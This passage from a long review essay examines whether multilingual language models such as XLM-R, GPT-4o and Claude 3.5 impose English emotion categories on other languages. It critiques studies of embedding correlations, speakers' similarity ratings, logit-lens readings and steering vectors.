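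Alignment can arise even without matched articles. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained small models on English plus French, Russian or Chinese, changing one part of the setup at a time. They taught each model a task in English and tested it in the other language. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, replacing the other language's Wikipedia text with web pages lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered it by 1.1 points, but giving each language its own copy of the bottom six of the model's eight layers lowered it by 22.6 points.

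Wu and colleagues suggest that languages have similarly shaped embeddings to begin with, and that a model with limited capacity saves space by representing similar meanings together. If they are right, a model trained without any Wikipedia articles would still align its languages. English would not necessarily be at the centre of that alignment, because the model could save space by finding a pattern that suits all its languages.

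Explicit alignment has a much clearer link to English. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, start with an English model M, the "teacher", and train a multilingual "student" M̂ on sentences s and their translations t. For each pair, training reduces this error:

(M(s) − M̂(s))² + (M(s) − M̂(t))²

The error is smallest when the student model gives both sentences the same embedding that the teacher model gave the English one. The formula doesn't account for how speakers of the other language use their words. Reimers and Gurevych present this as an advantage because the other languages get the useful properties of the English embeddings.

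That is a good reason to expect English emotion categories in an explicitly aligned model, but Havaldar's team did not measure them directly. They found that XLM-R and the aligned version agree better on English (0.483) than on the other languages (0.102 to 0.332), and concluded that explicit alignment fails to preserve the structure of non-English emotions. But this change in structure could also be an improvement. When Reimers and Gurevych averaged XLM-R's raw vectors to represent sentences, the resulting similarities correlated with people's ratings at 0.51 in English, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.26 in Arabic. After alignment, the correlations were about 0.8 in all three languages. A more direct test would compare English and Spanish emotions inside the aligned model, but Havaldar's paper doesn't report that comparison.

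Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, provide better evidence that alignment makes models less accurate about particular cultures. They applied four alignment methods to the same 12-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma, and compared its answers in six languages with and without each method. All four improved average accuracy on academic questions, whose answers should be the same everywhere, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. All four also lowered accuracy on questions whose answers depend on the country, by 3.4 points in the worst case. These questions did not name the country, so the model had to infer it from the language. Han and colleagues recovered some of the loss by adjusting the model's activations at particular layers. The losses are modest, and the study covers everyday cultural knowledge rather than emotion, but testing the same model with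 and without alignment isolates the effect of alignment, which comparing downloaded models cannot do.

### Weak baselines

The figure of 0.055 for Japanese is probably not a fair measure of how much English and Japanese emotion words have in common, which makes the rise to 0.485 less impressive. Different developers built the one-language models from different text, such as books, news and web pages for English, and encyclopaedias and news for Chinese. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to study models that researchers were using. But it means that some or even most of the disagreement between the models could come from their training data rather than cultural differences.

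The study lacks an obvious check, which is a comparison of two English models trained on different text. If those correlated at only 0.4, the 0.222 for English and Spanish would look much less like a difference between languages. Wu and colleagues trained separate one-language models in the same way, and found that their embeddings had similar structures in English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. They could rotate one model's embeddings onto another's to find translations. They tested general vocabulary and whole sentences, so emotion words might behave differently, but their results make near-zero agreement between languages hard to believe.

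People also agree far more than these models do. In the data of Kwon and colleagues, English and Korean speakers' similarity judgments correlate at 0.72, although the two languages are unrelated. That study used different words and a somewhat different calculation, so the comparison is rough. Still, the correlation of 0.055 between two of the models is so much lower that it is more likely to reflect noise than cultural differences. XLM-R's higher scores could then mean that it represents Spanish, Chinese and Japanese emotions better than the one-language models do.

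XLM-R's highest score for another language is 0.628, for Spanish, which is still below 0.72. The study has no judgments from Spanish speakers, so it can't show that the model imposes English emotion categories on them.

The team repeated the analysis with cosine similarity in place of ordinary distance and reports that the trends held. They did for XLM-R, but the correlations between one-language models turned negative: −0.219 for Spanish, −0.223 for Chinese and −0.05 for Japanese. Taken literally, the Spanish result means that emotions close together in English tend to be far apart in Spanish, which is implausible. The negative numbers are almost the same size as the original positive ones, so there may be a sign error. A few very large values in the vectors could also be distorting the distances, since Havaldar and colleagues do not mention correcting for them.

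The high score for English, 0.758, also has explanations that do not involve alignment. Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R on about 301 gigabytes of English, compared with 53 of Spanish, 69 of Japanese and 47 of simplified Chinese. They also found that adding languages to a model of fixed size makes it less accurate. In one test, average accuracy across languages fell from 71.8% to 67.7% when they trained on 100 languages instead of 7. XLM-R may therefore represent Spanish emotions less accurately than English ones because it was trained on less Spanish and has limited capacity. That would disadvantage Spanish speakers without giving "frustrado" the meaning of "frustrated".

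### A word list that starts in English

The 271 English words became only 247 different words in Spanish, 246 in Japanese and 210 in Chinese, so 61 entries on the Chinese list are repeats. If two English words have the same Chinese translation, the distance between them in Chinese is zero in any model. The repeats probably lower the correlation between English and Chinese, and may help to explain why Chinese has the lowest score of the three in XLM-R.

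The method can show that a model has lost English distinctions in Chinese, but not that it has lost Chinese distinctions, which is what one would most like to know. If Chinese speakers distinguish two feelings where English has one word, the list contains at most one of them, so a model could confuse the two completely without affecting its score.

Translation also determines which words count as a pair. The researchers explain that "I feel frustrated" translates into Chinese with "jǔsàng" (沮丧), but that a Chinese speaker might say something else in the same situation. "Jǔsàng" is closer to "dejected", so a model that wrongly puts it near anger will correlate more with English than one that correctly puts it near sadness. Because the correlation is averaged over 271 words, we can't tell whether a higher score comes from errors like this or from fewer random mistakes.

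The short sentences add another problem because they were machine-translated from English, which uses "I am" for both personality and current feelings. "Soy alegre" means "I am a cheerful person", while someone who feels cheerful right now would say "estoy alegre". The Spanish position for joy therefore partly reflects personality.

Human translators would help with mistakes like that, but they wouldn't solve the problem of matching words. When Kwon and colleagues asked 25 people fluent in English and Korean to translate 57 emotion concepts, the translators' average agreement was 66.5%. A better approach is to start with words from both languages and allow a word to have several matches or none, as *EVOKE* does for Korean and English. Ries and colleagues instead took the words in each language from people's own descriptions of their feelings.

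### English or a common pattern

The study compares the other languages only with English. XLM-R's emotion words became more similar to English, but perhaps all four languages became more similar to one another. The team could have checked this by comparing Spanish with Japanese, since they already had the embeddings for both.

A rough calculation shows what to look for. If Spanish and Japanese resembled each other only because both resembled English, their correlation in XLM-R would be about the product of their correlations with English:

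0.628 × 0.485 ≈ 0.30

A figure near 0.30 would fit the claim that English is the centre. A much higher figure would mean that Spanish and Japanese share a pattern the English embeddings don't account for. The published scores are averages over many emotions, so 0.30 is only a rough guide.

The common pattern could be close to a plain division into good and bad feelings. In the team's illustration, XLM-R's English embeddings put joy about 28 units from both anger and sadness, but only 4 to 7 from happiness and elation. In the English-only model, by contrast, elation is nearly as far from joy as sadness is. Four distances are weak evidence, but if XLM-R divides emotions this way in every language, the languages will all correlate with one another whether or not English has any special role.

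### Pride and shame

The other experiments dealt with differences that psychologists had already documented. Havaldar and colleagues cite a study of about 1,000 schoolchildren in which Japanese children expressed the most shame and American children the most pride. Based on this and similar work, they expected English "pride" to be more pleasant and more arousing than its Japanese counterpart, and English "shame" to be more unpleasant.

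To test this in XLM-R and its aligned version, they built a valence axis from ten emotions. They averaged the embeddings of five pleasant ones, such as "happy" and "delighted", and five unpleasant ones, such as "miserable" and "afraid". The axis runs from the unpleasant average to the pleasant one. If v is its direction and m is its midpoint, the valence of an emotion with embedding x is:

valence(x) = (x − m) · v

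They built an arousal axis the same way, with words like "alarmed" at one end and "sleepy" at the other, and averaged the English and Japanese versions of each axis. Ekman's six basic emotions landed roughly where psychologists would put them. As expected, English pride came out slightly more pleasant than Japanese pride, and English shame slightly more unpleasant than Japanese shame. English pride was not more arousing than Japanese pride. The team considers the result inconclusive.

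It would have been hard to interpret in any case, because how often people express an emotion is a poor guide to how pleasant they find it. Japanese children may express more shame without finding it any less unpleasant. Japanese speakers' ratings of the words would have been a better standard. The axis words are also translations from English, and one of the five unpleasant ones is "frustrated".

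To test GPT-3, the researchers wrote six scenarios, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers. They measured how likely the model was to continue with "I feel proud", "happy", "ashamed" or "embarrassed", in English and in Japanese. They expected the pride words to be more likely in English and the shame words to be more likely in Japanese, but found no consistent pattern. In the award scenario, "proud" was more likely in Japanese.

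Each score is the sum of the log probabilities of the sentence's tokens. Longer sentences tend to get lower totals, and the same sentence can have different numbers of tokens in English and Japanese, so it is safer to compare two words within each language first than to compare totals between languages. After the award, GPT-3 gave "proud" a log probability of −17.8 and "ashamed" −24.9 in English, which makes "proud" about 1,200 times as likely. In Japanese the figures were −14.2 and −22.6, or about 4,100 times as likely. The gap between the two words was larger in Japanese in all three scenarios about the speaker's own success, the opposite of what the team expected. The Japanese words may differ in length too, so this isn't conclusive either. But "proud" was the likeliest of the four words in both languages in all six scenarios, so the scores showed no sign of the expected Japanese preference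 for shame.

### Asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The last experiment is the closest to what chatbot users would notice. The team took 19 questions from research on how emotions differ between cultures, such as how you would feel if your parents moved in right after your wedding, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer each in one sentence beginning "I would feel...". For Japan, for example, one version asked the question in English and included the sentence "You live in Japan", while the other asked it in Japanese without mentioning the country. Eight volunteers, two for each language, rated from 1 to 7 how closely each answer matched what they would expect from a native speaker.

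Chinese- and Japanese-speaking volunteers rated answers in their own language lower than English answers prompted with "You live in China" or "You live in Japan". English answers to English questions were rated highest, and Spanish answers were rated higher than Chinese or Japanese ones. The two raters for each language mostly agreed, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.90. But different people rated each language, and the English-speaking pair may have been more generous. The comparison between own-language answers and English answers prompted with a country is stronger because the same people rated both.

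Even so, the two versions differed in more than language, since only the English one named the country. A Japanese question that included "You live in Japan" would have separated the two effects. *CULEMO* (2025), a later benchmark of emotion prediction, named the country in both English and local-language prompts. The prompt's language still made a significant difference, generally a larger one for open models than for proprietary ones. The volunteers in the 2023 study also gave each answer a single rating for both content and wording, so awkward Japanese could have lowered the score of a culturally sensible answer.

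Translation may have caused some of the inappropriate answers. In the paper's main example, GPT-4 was asked how it would feel about confronting a friend in their home. Told in English "You live in Japan", it answered that it would be nervous but determined to resolve the problem. Asked in Japanese, it said this would be "a fun and exciting experience", which the raters judged inappropriate. But the Japanese question used "taiketsu" (対決), a word for a showdown that people also use for games and contests. GPT-4's reply would be sensible if the question were about playing a friend at a video game.

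A slide from the researchers' talk has a worse error. The English question is about guests who keep their shoes on in your home, but the Chinese version is about guests who take them off. If the volunteers rated answers to that version, some of the low Chinese scores reflect a different question. Two examples from 19 questions in three languages don't show how common such mistakes were, but the team chose both to illustrate its findings.

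Havaldar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4, prompted in Japanese, responds like "an American fluent in Japanese". The ratings support only the narrower claim that its Japanese answers were not what Japanese speakers expected. Nobody asked Americans whether the answers sounded American, and few Americans would describe confronting a friend as fun and exciting, as GPT-4 did.

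## Korean and English speakers compared with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5

Havaldar's team had no speakers' judgments to compare with its embeddings. Kwon and colleagues asked large groups of English and Korean speakers, and two chatbots, how similar different emotions are to each other. They could then check whether a model working in Korean answers more like Korean speakers or English speakers, which makes their study the cleanest test so far of the emotion categories in models' answers.

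The study covers 57 emotion concepts, such as guilt, awe and nostalgia, which make 1,596 pairs. That is too many for one person to rate, so each of 839 native English speakers rated the similarity of 30 random pairs, and each of 369 native Korean speakers rated 60. The scale ran from 0 (completely different) to 100 (very similar), and the researchers averaged the ratings for each pair. They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rate every pair ten times in each language and averaged those ratings too.

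### Comparing tables of similarities

The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the results. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method for neuroscience. Like the method Havaldar's team used, it compares tables of similarities or distances instead of raw numbers. For emotion words, researchers only have to pair words such as Korean "seulpeum" (슬픔) and English "sadness". They don't have to assume that the two mean the same thing, because the method tests whether each has the same relations to the other words on its list.

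Each table becomes a list of 1,596 similarities. The usual next step is to rank each list and correlate the ranks, which gives Spearman's ρ. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend ranks because there is seldom reason to think that two sets of similarities rise and fall in exact proportion. If Korean speakers simply avoid the ends of the scale, for instance, their ranks stay the same. When there are no ties, the formula is:

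ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. An example with made-up ratings for three pairs:

| Pair | English rating (rank) | Korean rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| unhappiness and despair | 80 (1) | 60 (2) |
| unhappiness and anger | 50 (2) | 70 (1) |
| anger and despair | 40 (3) | 45 (3) |

The first two pairs each differ by one rank and the third by none, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

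### Where the speakers differ

The real ratings from English and Korean speakers had a correlation of ρ = 0.72. Both groups separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and they agreed almost exactly on some pairs of emotions. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the pair fear and nostalgia scored about 0.11 in both languages, and the pair peace and triumph scored 0.50.

Korean and English speakers disagreed about other pairs, with English speakers rating guilt as closer to shame and awe as closer to joy. To see each emotion's closest relations, the team kept only the strongest quarter of the links in each table. "Unhappiness" was grouped with active emotions such as anger and exasperation in Korean, but with despair, hopelessness and devastation in English. The pattern is roughly reversed for "frustration", where the English word is the more active one. A chatbot that treated the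 Korean word for "unhappiness" like its English counterpart might console someone who is closer to being angry.

Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so the two groups' ratings share about 52% of their variation. Kwon and colleagues take the other 48% as a sign of language-specific patterns. Some of it must be ordinary disagreement among people, since two samples of English speakers would not match perfectly either.

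### The models' ratings

| Correlation | With English speakers | With Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Korean speakers | 0.72 | – |
| GPT-4o, in English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5, in English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, in Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, in Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.75 with Korean speakers is only slightly higher than the 0.72 that a perfect copy of the English speakers' ratings would score without containing anything specific to Korean. Prompting the models in Korean raised their correlations only slightly above 0.72. The models' ratings also differed much less between the two languages than the speakers' ratings did. GPT-4o's Korean and English answers correlated at 0.90 and Claude 3.5's at 0.93, compared with 0.72 for the two groups of people.

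Because the groups resemble each other, a model that matches one will partly match the other. A partial correlation corrects for this. It measures how closely the model M follows English speakers E once we remove everything that Korean speakers' ratings K could predict about either:

r(M,E | K) = [r(M,E) − r(M,K) × r(E,K)] / √{[1 − r(M,K)²] × [1 − r(E,K)²]}

For GPT-4o in Korean, this is:

(0.88 − 0.75 × 0.72) / √[(1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.72²)] = 0.340 / 0.459 ≈ 0.74

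Swapping the two groups gives the part of the match that is specific to Korean speakers:

(0.75 − 0.88 × 0.72) / √[(1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.72²)] = 0.116 / 0.330 ≈ 0.35

For Claude 3.5 in Korean, the figures are 0.74 and 0.41. When the models answered in English, their partial correlations with Korean speakers were 0.19 and 0.20. So Korean prompts roughly doubled the part of the match specific to Korean speakers, but it remained much smaller than the part specific to English speakers.

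These calculations are approximate because the formula assumes a single type of correlation throughout. The paper gives the 0.72 between speakers as Spearman's ρ but labels the models' correlations r, which normally means Pearson's correlation.

The paper's own regressions give much the same picture. They predict a model's ratings from both groups' ratings at once. For Korean prompts, English speakers' ratings had a weight of 0.697 for GPT-4o and 0.680 for Claude 3.5, while Korean speakers' ratings had weights of 0.366 and 0.438. The researchers also measured how much each group added to a regression that already contained the other. For GPT-4o in Korean, adding English speakers improved the fit by a χ² of 1,039, and adding Korean speakers improved it by 195. If these are likelihood-ratio tests, as seems likely, they convert to partial correlations:

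√(1 − e^(−χ²/1,596)) ≈ 0.69 for English speakers and 0.34 for Korean speakers

That is close to 0.74 and 0.35, so mixing the types of correlation probably did little harm.

The p-values deserve less weight. For the correlations, the team shuffled the emotion labels 10,000 times to see how high they could get by chance. Nili and colleagues explain that shuffling tests whether two tables are related at all and is the wrong way to test whether one match is better than another. The regressions do test this, but they seem to treat all 1,596 pairs as independent, although each emotion appears in 56 of them. The gap between 0.88 and 0.75 is probably wide enough to pass a stricter test. The rise from 0.71 to 0.75 might not be, although Claude 3.5's ratings changed in the same direction.

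### Could noisy Korean ratings explain the gap?

The English ratings come from *Representations of emotion concepts* (Kwon, Wager and Phillips, 2022), an earlier study with 58 concepts. A model will correlate less with Korean speakers if their averages contain more random error, even if it represents both languages equally well. This problem is smaller than it looks from the sample sizes, because each Korean speaker rated twice as many pairs. The averages therefore contain about 15 English and 14 Korean ratings per pair.

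The quality of the ratings is a bigger worry. Korean speakers rated envy and relaxedness, boredom and horror, and happiness and regret as moderately similar, while English speakers rated all three pairs as dissimilar. Random clicking by some of the Korean panel could explain these odd results, because it would pull every average towards the middle. Opposites would then look more alike, and close relatives such as guilt and shame would look less alike, as they do in the Korean data. But Korean speakers may also really see more in common between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations using the published averages.

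We can work out how bad the noise would have to be. The reliability of a set of averages is the share of their variation that isn't random error, and random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability. Imposition means that the model's Korean ratings match English speakers (0.88) better than Korean speakers do (0.72). Noise in the English ratings lowers both numbers equally, and averaging ten answers should remove most of the noise from the model's ratings. That leaves R, the reliability of the Korean averages. Noise would explain the whole gap if:

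0.72 / √R = 0.88, so R = (0.72 / 0.88)² ≈ 0.67

If R is higher than that, the finding of imposition holds. A standard way to estimate R is to split the participants into two random groups and correlate their averages. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of slang and idioms, did this to set an upper bound on how well a model could match people. Kwon's paper doesn't report an estimate of R.

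Still, 0.67 seems low. Claude 3.5's correlation of 0.93 with English speakers implies a reliability of at least 0.93², or 0.86, for the English averages. The Korean averages are based on almost as many ratings per pair, so individual Korean raters would have to be less than half as consistent as English ones for R to fall to 0.67. And if R were that low, the true correlation between the two groups would be between 0.88 and 0.95, which would leave little difference between them for the models to miss.

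The effect of prompting in Korean also suggests that noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it probably exaggerates it. If the Korean averages were just a noisier version of the English ones, answers that moved away from those of English speakers should have moved away from those of Korean speakers too. Instead, prompting in Korean moved both models' answers closer to those of Korean speakers.

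### English categories or exaggerated valence

The study has no third group of speakers, so it can't show that the models' pattern is specifically English. The models may exaggerate the division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions in any language and happen to match English speakers better because Korean speakers' ratings cross that division more often.

The 2022 study by Kwon and colleagues offers some precedent for this. It compared English speakers' ratings with embeddings from GPT-3 and two versions of word2vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. GPT-3's embeddings correlated with the ratings at 0.74 and word2vec's at about 0.35. All three models made pairs such as happiness and sadness too dissimilar, and pairs such as happiness and love too similar.

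GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 match English speakers so closely in English that they can't have much of this bias there. They could have more of it in Korean, where the match falls to 0.88. Repeating the analysis with only the unpleasant emotions would be an easy way to check, but the paper doesn't report doing this. If the models still matched English speakers better on pairs such as guilt and shame, or unhappiness and anger, valence could not be the explanation.

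### A list of concepts chosen in English

Like Havaldar's team, the researchers first chose their concepts in English, but they had them translated more carefully. The 25 translators often disagreed, so four other bilingual experts reviewed the translations, partly by translating them back into English, and decided the final list by majority.

Even careful translation can affect the results. Back-translation favours Korean words with a close English match, which may not be the words Korean speakers use most. The choice of word also affects its measured distance from other words. If the list translates "shame" with a word that also suggests shyness, such as "pukkŭrŏpta", its distance from "guilt" might reflect that choice more than how Korean speakers understand shame in general.

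An English list also leaves out Korean words that have no English equivalent. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) uses 19 Korean emotion adjectives with no single-word English equivalent and 27 English ones with no Korean equivalent. Leaving such words out probably makes the models look better at Korean than they are. Kwon and colleagues plan to add concepts unique to Korean.

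Jung's team used models trained only on Korean and English. For each word, they measured the distance to the nearest word in the other language. On average, this distance was greater for words without an equivalent than for words with one. This held in 94% of 4,000 setups from Korean to English, and in 97% from English to Korean. A classifier that used these distances ranked a Korean word without an equivalent above one with an equivalent about 81% of the time. So models with more Korean training can represent some of these words as different from anything in English. However, the researchers had first picked the embeddings that best separated correct translations from incorrect ones, and they did not compare the results with speakers' similarity judgments.

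### Ratings and ordinary use

People usually describe a situation to a chatbot rather than ask it to rate the similarity of guilt and shame on a scale of 100, and the context can make a word's meaning clear. A model might therefore rate Korean words as an English speaker would and still understand them in a Korean message. It could also have learned the right ratings from dictionaries but use the words poorly.

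The wording of the question also matters. *Investigating the structure of emotions by analyzing similarity and association* (2026) asked people about 48 emotion words and found that they gave more scores of zero for similarity than for association. Happiness and regret aren't similar, but one can easily bring the other to mind. If the Korean question suggested association a little more strongly than the English one, that could explain some of the strange pairs. It would also lower the correlation between the two groups, even if their emotion categories were the same.

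Jung and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that used a more natural task. English-centred models struggled to respond appropriately to situations involving Korean emotion words with no English equivalent. This is consistent with the ratings, but Kwon's list leaves out such words. Nobody has shown that a model's similarity ratings predict how well it answers Korean speakers who describe their feelings.

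Kwon's team also goes beyond its data in concluding that the training language influences the models' "underlying semantic structures". The study collected the models' ratings but did not examine their internal representations or vary their training data. The team plans to test models trained mainly on Korean. If such a model matched Korean speakers even when prompted in English, the mix of training languages would be a much more convincing explanation. If it still matched English speakers better, whether prompted in Korean or English, the word list or noise in the Korean ratings would be a more likely explanation.

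### No repeats on newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 several times since the study. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison with 2026 models or with speakers of another pair of languages. So we don't know whether the gap has closed, or whether it was a different size in other languages.

Related studies each lack something essential to this test. *Large Language Models versus Native Speakers in Emotional Assessment of Russian Words* compares seven models with Russian speakers' ratings of 1,800 nouns for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. It has no second group of speakers, so it can't show whether the models' errors make them more like English speakers. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* covers English and Chinese but builds its emotion space from the internal features of two older models. Ries and colleagues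 also study representations instead of answers. Deas, Perez Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Evaluating Working Emotion Vocabularies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, examine which emotion terms models understand well or poorly, not whose categories they follow.

One recent study suggests that prompting in the local language can make results worse. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) had models answer as people from Mexico and Chile, and concluded that the models' knowledge of these cultures was better encoded in English than in Spanish. But it tested which emotions people express, so it doesn't contradict the small improvement in similarity ratings with Korean prompts.

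Repeating Kwon's test on a new model would require no new human ratings and only about 32,000 short responses, ten for each pair in both languages.

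## Whether models work through English, and whether emotion directions transfer between languages

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave Korean emotion words ratings that were closer to English speakers' ratings than Korean speakers' ratings are, but we can't tell from ratings how that happens inside a model. Possibly, a model converts words from other languages into something close to English in its early layers, does most of its processing in that form, and translates the result at the end. A Spanish user's "frustrado" would then become something like "frustrated", and the model would respond as if the user were angry rather than discouraged. Researchers have looked for this process by reading and altering models' middle layers.

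### Reading the middle layers

The usual tool is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally uses only the vector from its final layer to choose the next token. It multiplies that vector by a large table W, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and so gives every token a score, called a logit. The logit lens does the same with the vector h from an earlier layer:

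token = argmax softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and argmax picks the most probable token. The result is roughly the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied the lens to four open models from 2024. In one example, Llama 3.1 writes "eau", "lac" and "soleil" while continuing a French sentence about a boat. The lens shows "water", "lake" and "sun" in the layers before the French nouns appear, but no English versions of small words such as "du" and "le". In a Dutch example, "growing" appears several tokens before the model writes the Dutch verb "kweken", so the model may be planning ahead in English.

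The team then had each model generate 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the layers. The results for Mandarin were:

| Model | Languages in the developers' training plan | Words whose English equivalent appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 (35B) | 23 | 41% |

Mandarin is the most useful of the four languages in the study because it shares no spellings with English. When a model writes "water" in Dutch, the lens can't show which language the word belongs to, because the spelling is the same in both. In all four languages, nouns and verbs passed through English forms much more often than prepositions and articles did. Emotion words are also content words, so they probably follow the same pattern as nouns and verbs, but the study doesn't report them separately.

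The models trained on more languages used English forms less. Schut and colleagues suggest that size may also matter, because smaller models have less space and so rely more on English. But Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and relied on English less, so size can't be the main reason.

The lens itself is biased toward English, because it has to return a token from the model's vocabulary, and these vocabularies typically hold many whole English words while splitting words from other languages into pieces. Even if a model's concept of water belonged to no language, the lens might still print "water". Majid's objection to the colexification networks also applies here, since an English label on a vector doesn't show that the vector has the English word's meaning.

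### Steering with English vectors

Steering gets around the labelling problem because it changes what the model writes. Researchers compute a direction from contrasting examples, such as sentences about love and sentences about hate, and add it to the model's vector h at some layer while it generates text:

v = h(love) − h(hate)

h ← h + γv

The number γ sets how strongly the steering vectors affect the model's output. Schut and colleagues made these vectors for 72 words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, using ten sentences per word in each language. They counted an attempt as a success if the model's sentence contained the target word and was still coherent. English vectors worked best overall, even better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in. They argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the languages share the model's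 internal space equally. They conclude that models instead choose content words in a space close to English and translate them in later layers.

That doesn't quite follow, because models trained mostly on English probably represent English sentences more consistently. Ten English sentences would then give a more accurate direction than ten Dutch ones, even in a fully shared space. Using hundreds of sentences per word in the experiment could separate these explanations, since it would reduce random error without removing a real bias toward English.

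### An English pivot or a shared concept space

The rival view is that the middle layers use language-independent concepts that are biased towards English because most of the training text was English. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) support this view in *Lost in Multilinguality* with a test of factual knowledge. They asked two models questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" in up to 12 languages, and used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers.

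In the middle layers, the vectors for the same question in English and another language became very similar, with cosine similarity peaking at around 0.8 even for Arabic. The models switched to the language of the question only near the end, from layer 28 of 32 in LLaMA 2 and layer 19 of 24 in BLOOM. Some errors arose during this switch. When asked in Chinese about Canada's capital, LLaMA 2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto". A model could similarly represent a Spanish speaker's discouragement correctly and then choose the wrong word for it, so a poor answer doesn't prove that the model represented the emotion poorly.

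English made up 89.7% of LLaMA 2's training data and 31.3% of BLOOM's. When the questions were in Chinese, the lens returned mostly English words from LLaMA 2's middle and upper layers, but a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages in Latin script from BLOOM's. This counts against the idea that every multilingual model has to translate into English, and suggests that the training data determines which language, if any, dominates. The difference could have other causes, because LLaMA 2 also has about 12 times as many parameters as BLOOM and a different developer. But Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, cite earlier work that also supports the training-data explanation. It found that the middle layers of a Chinese version of Llama relied mainly on Chinese, whatever language the question was in.

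The view that models work through English is closer than it sounds to the view that they use a concept space independent of language, and researchers disagree about which one a well-known 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues supports. Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that LLaMA 2 uses English as a pivot, while Schut and colleagues cite it as evidence for a language-independent space. Under either view, English categories could shape how a model represents emotion words. A model that translates "frustrado" into "frustrated" loses the difference in meaning between the two words, and a model with a shared concept space may never have learned that difference if it learned about frustration mostly from English texts.

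Martins and Dunn question whether the middle layers are independent of language. They took 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and ran them through the smallest Llama 3.2 model. They averaged the vectors for each language and measured which average each sentence was closest to. At the first, middle and last of the model's 16 layers, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. If a layer ignored language, a Spanish sentence would be no closer to the Spanish average than its French translation is.

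They also tested 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). The model's representations of these strings fell between those of the two languages, but from the fourth layer on they were closer to Spanish. So a model can also pull one non-English language towards another.

These results come from a single model with about a billion parameters, and they show only that a sentence's language can be identified from the model's vectors in every layer. A vector can mark a sentence as Spanish and still encode an English concept of frustration. But a model needs information about the language to treat "frustrado" differently from "frustrated".

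### Emotion patterns that recur across languages

Studies of emotion in language models mostly report that languages share a common structure. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) took neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions and used them to find the directions along which a model's vectors change with emotion. They then compared these directions with eight collections of text written by people, in English and five other languages. The collections include Reddit comments, Hindi short stories, and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

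For each emotion label, Reichman and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the texts with that label and compared the result with the average from the rewritten sentences. In the chat version of Llama 3.1, the mean cosine was 0.93 for the English collections and 0.94 for the non-English ones. The other models gave similar results. The largest gap was in one version of OLMo 2, which scored 0.88 for English and 0.83 for non-English. They describe this as a universal emotional subspace.

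The word "universal" is too strong. The main results give no cosine for mismatched emotions, such as anger in Hindi against sadness in the rewritten sentences, so we can't tell how much of the 0.94 comes from emotion and how much from features that all these texts share. When the team trained probes to identify the emotion of individual texts, average accuracy ranged from 39% to 47%. The probes did about as well on other languages as on English, which suggests that the models don't represent emotion only in English. But a method that gives more than half the texts the wrong broad label is unlikely to detect a subtle difference between two kinds of frustration.

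*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* compares English and Chinese in more detail. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. For each language separately, the researchers collected the features activated by words related to 26 emotions and used them to predict people's valence and arousal ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words.

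The features common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did, and better than features outside both emotion sets. But a regression trained on one language was less accurate in the other, so the languages may still differ. Emotion was also defined very broadly, which makes the common features less specific to emotion than they sound. In one setup, using Google's Gemma 2, the English set had 8,249 features and the Chinese set 7,947, each about half of the model's roughly 16,000. Two random sets of that size would have about 4,000 features in common.

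The study also successfully steered the models towards emotions such as fear and amusement. But it made separate steering vectors for English and Chinese and used each in its own language, so it did not test whether the vectors transfer between languages.

In both studies, people or researchers chose the emotion labels beforehand. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* mainly tested valence and arousal, which are a poor test of whether models impose English categories. Ries and colleagues also looked for valence and arousal, but they derived groups of emotion words from the models without fixed labels too.

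### Shared and separate emotion neurons

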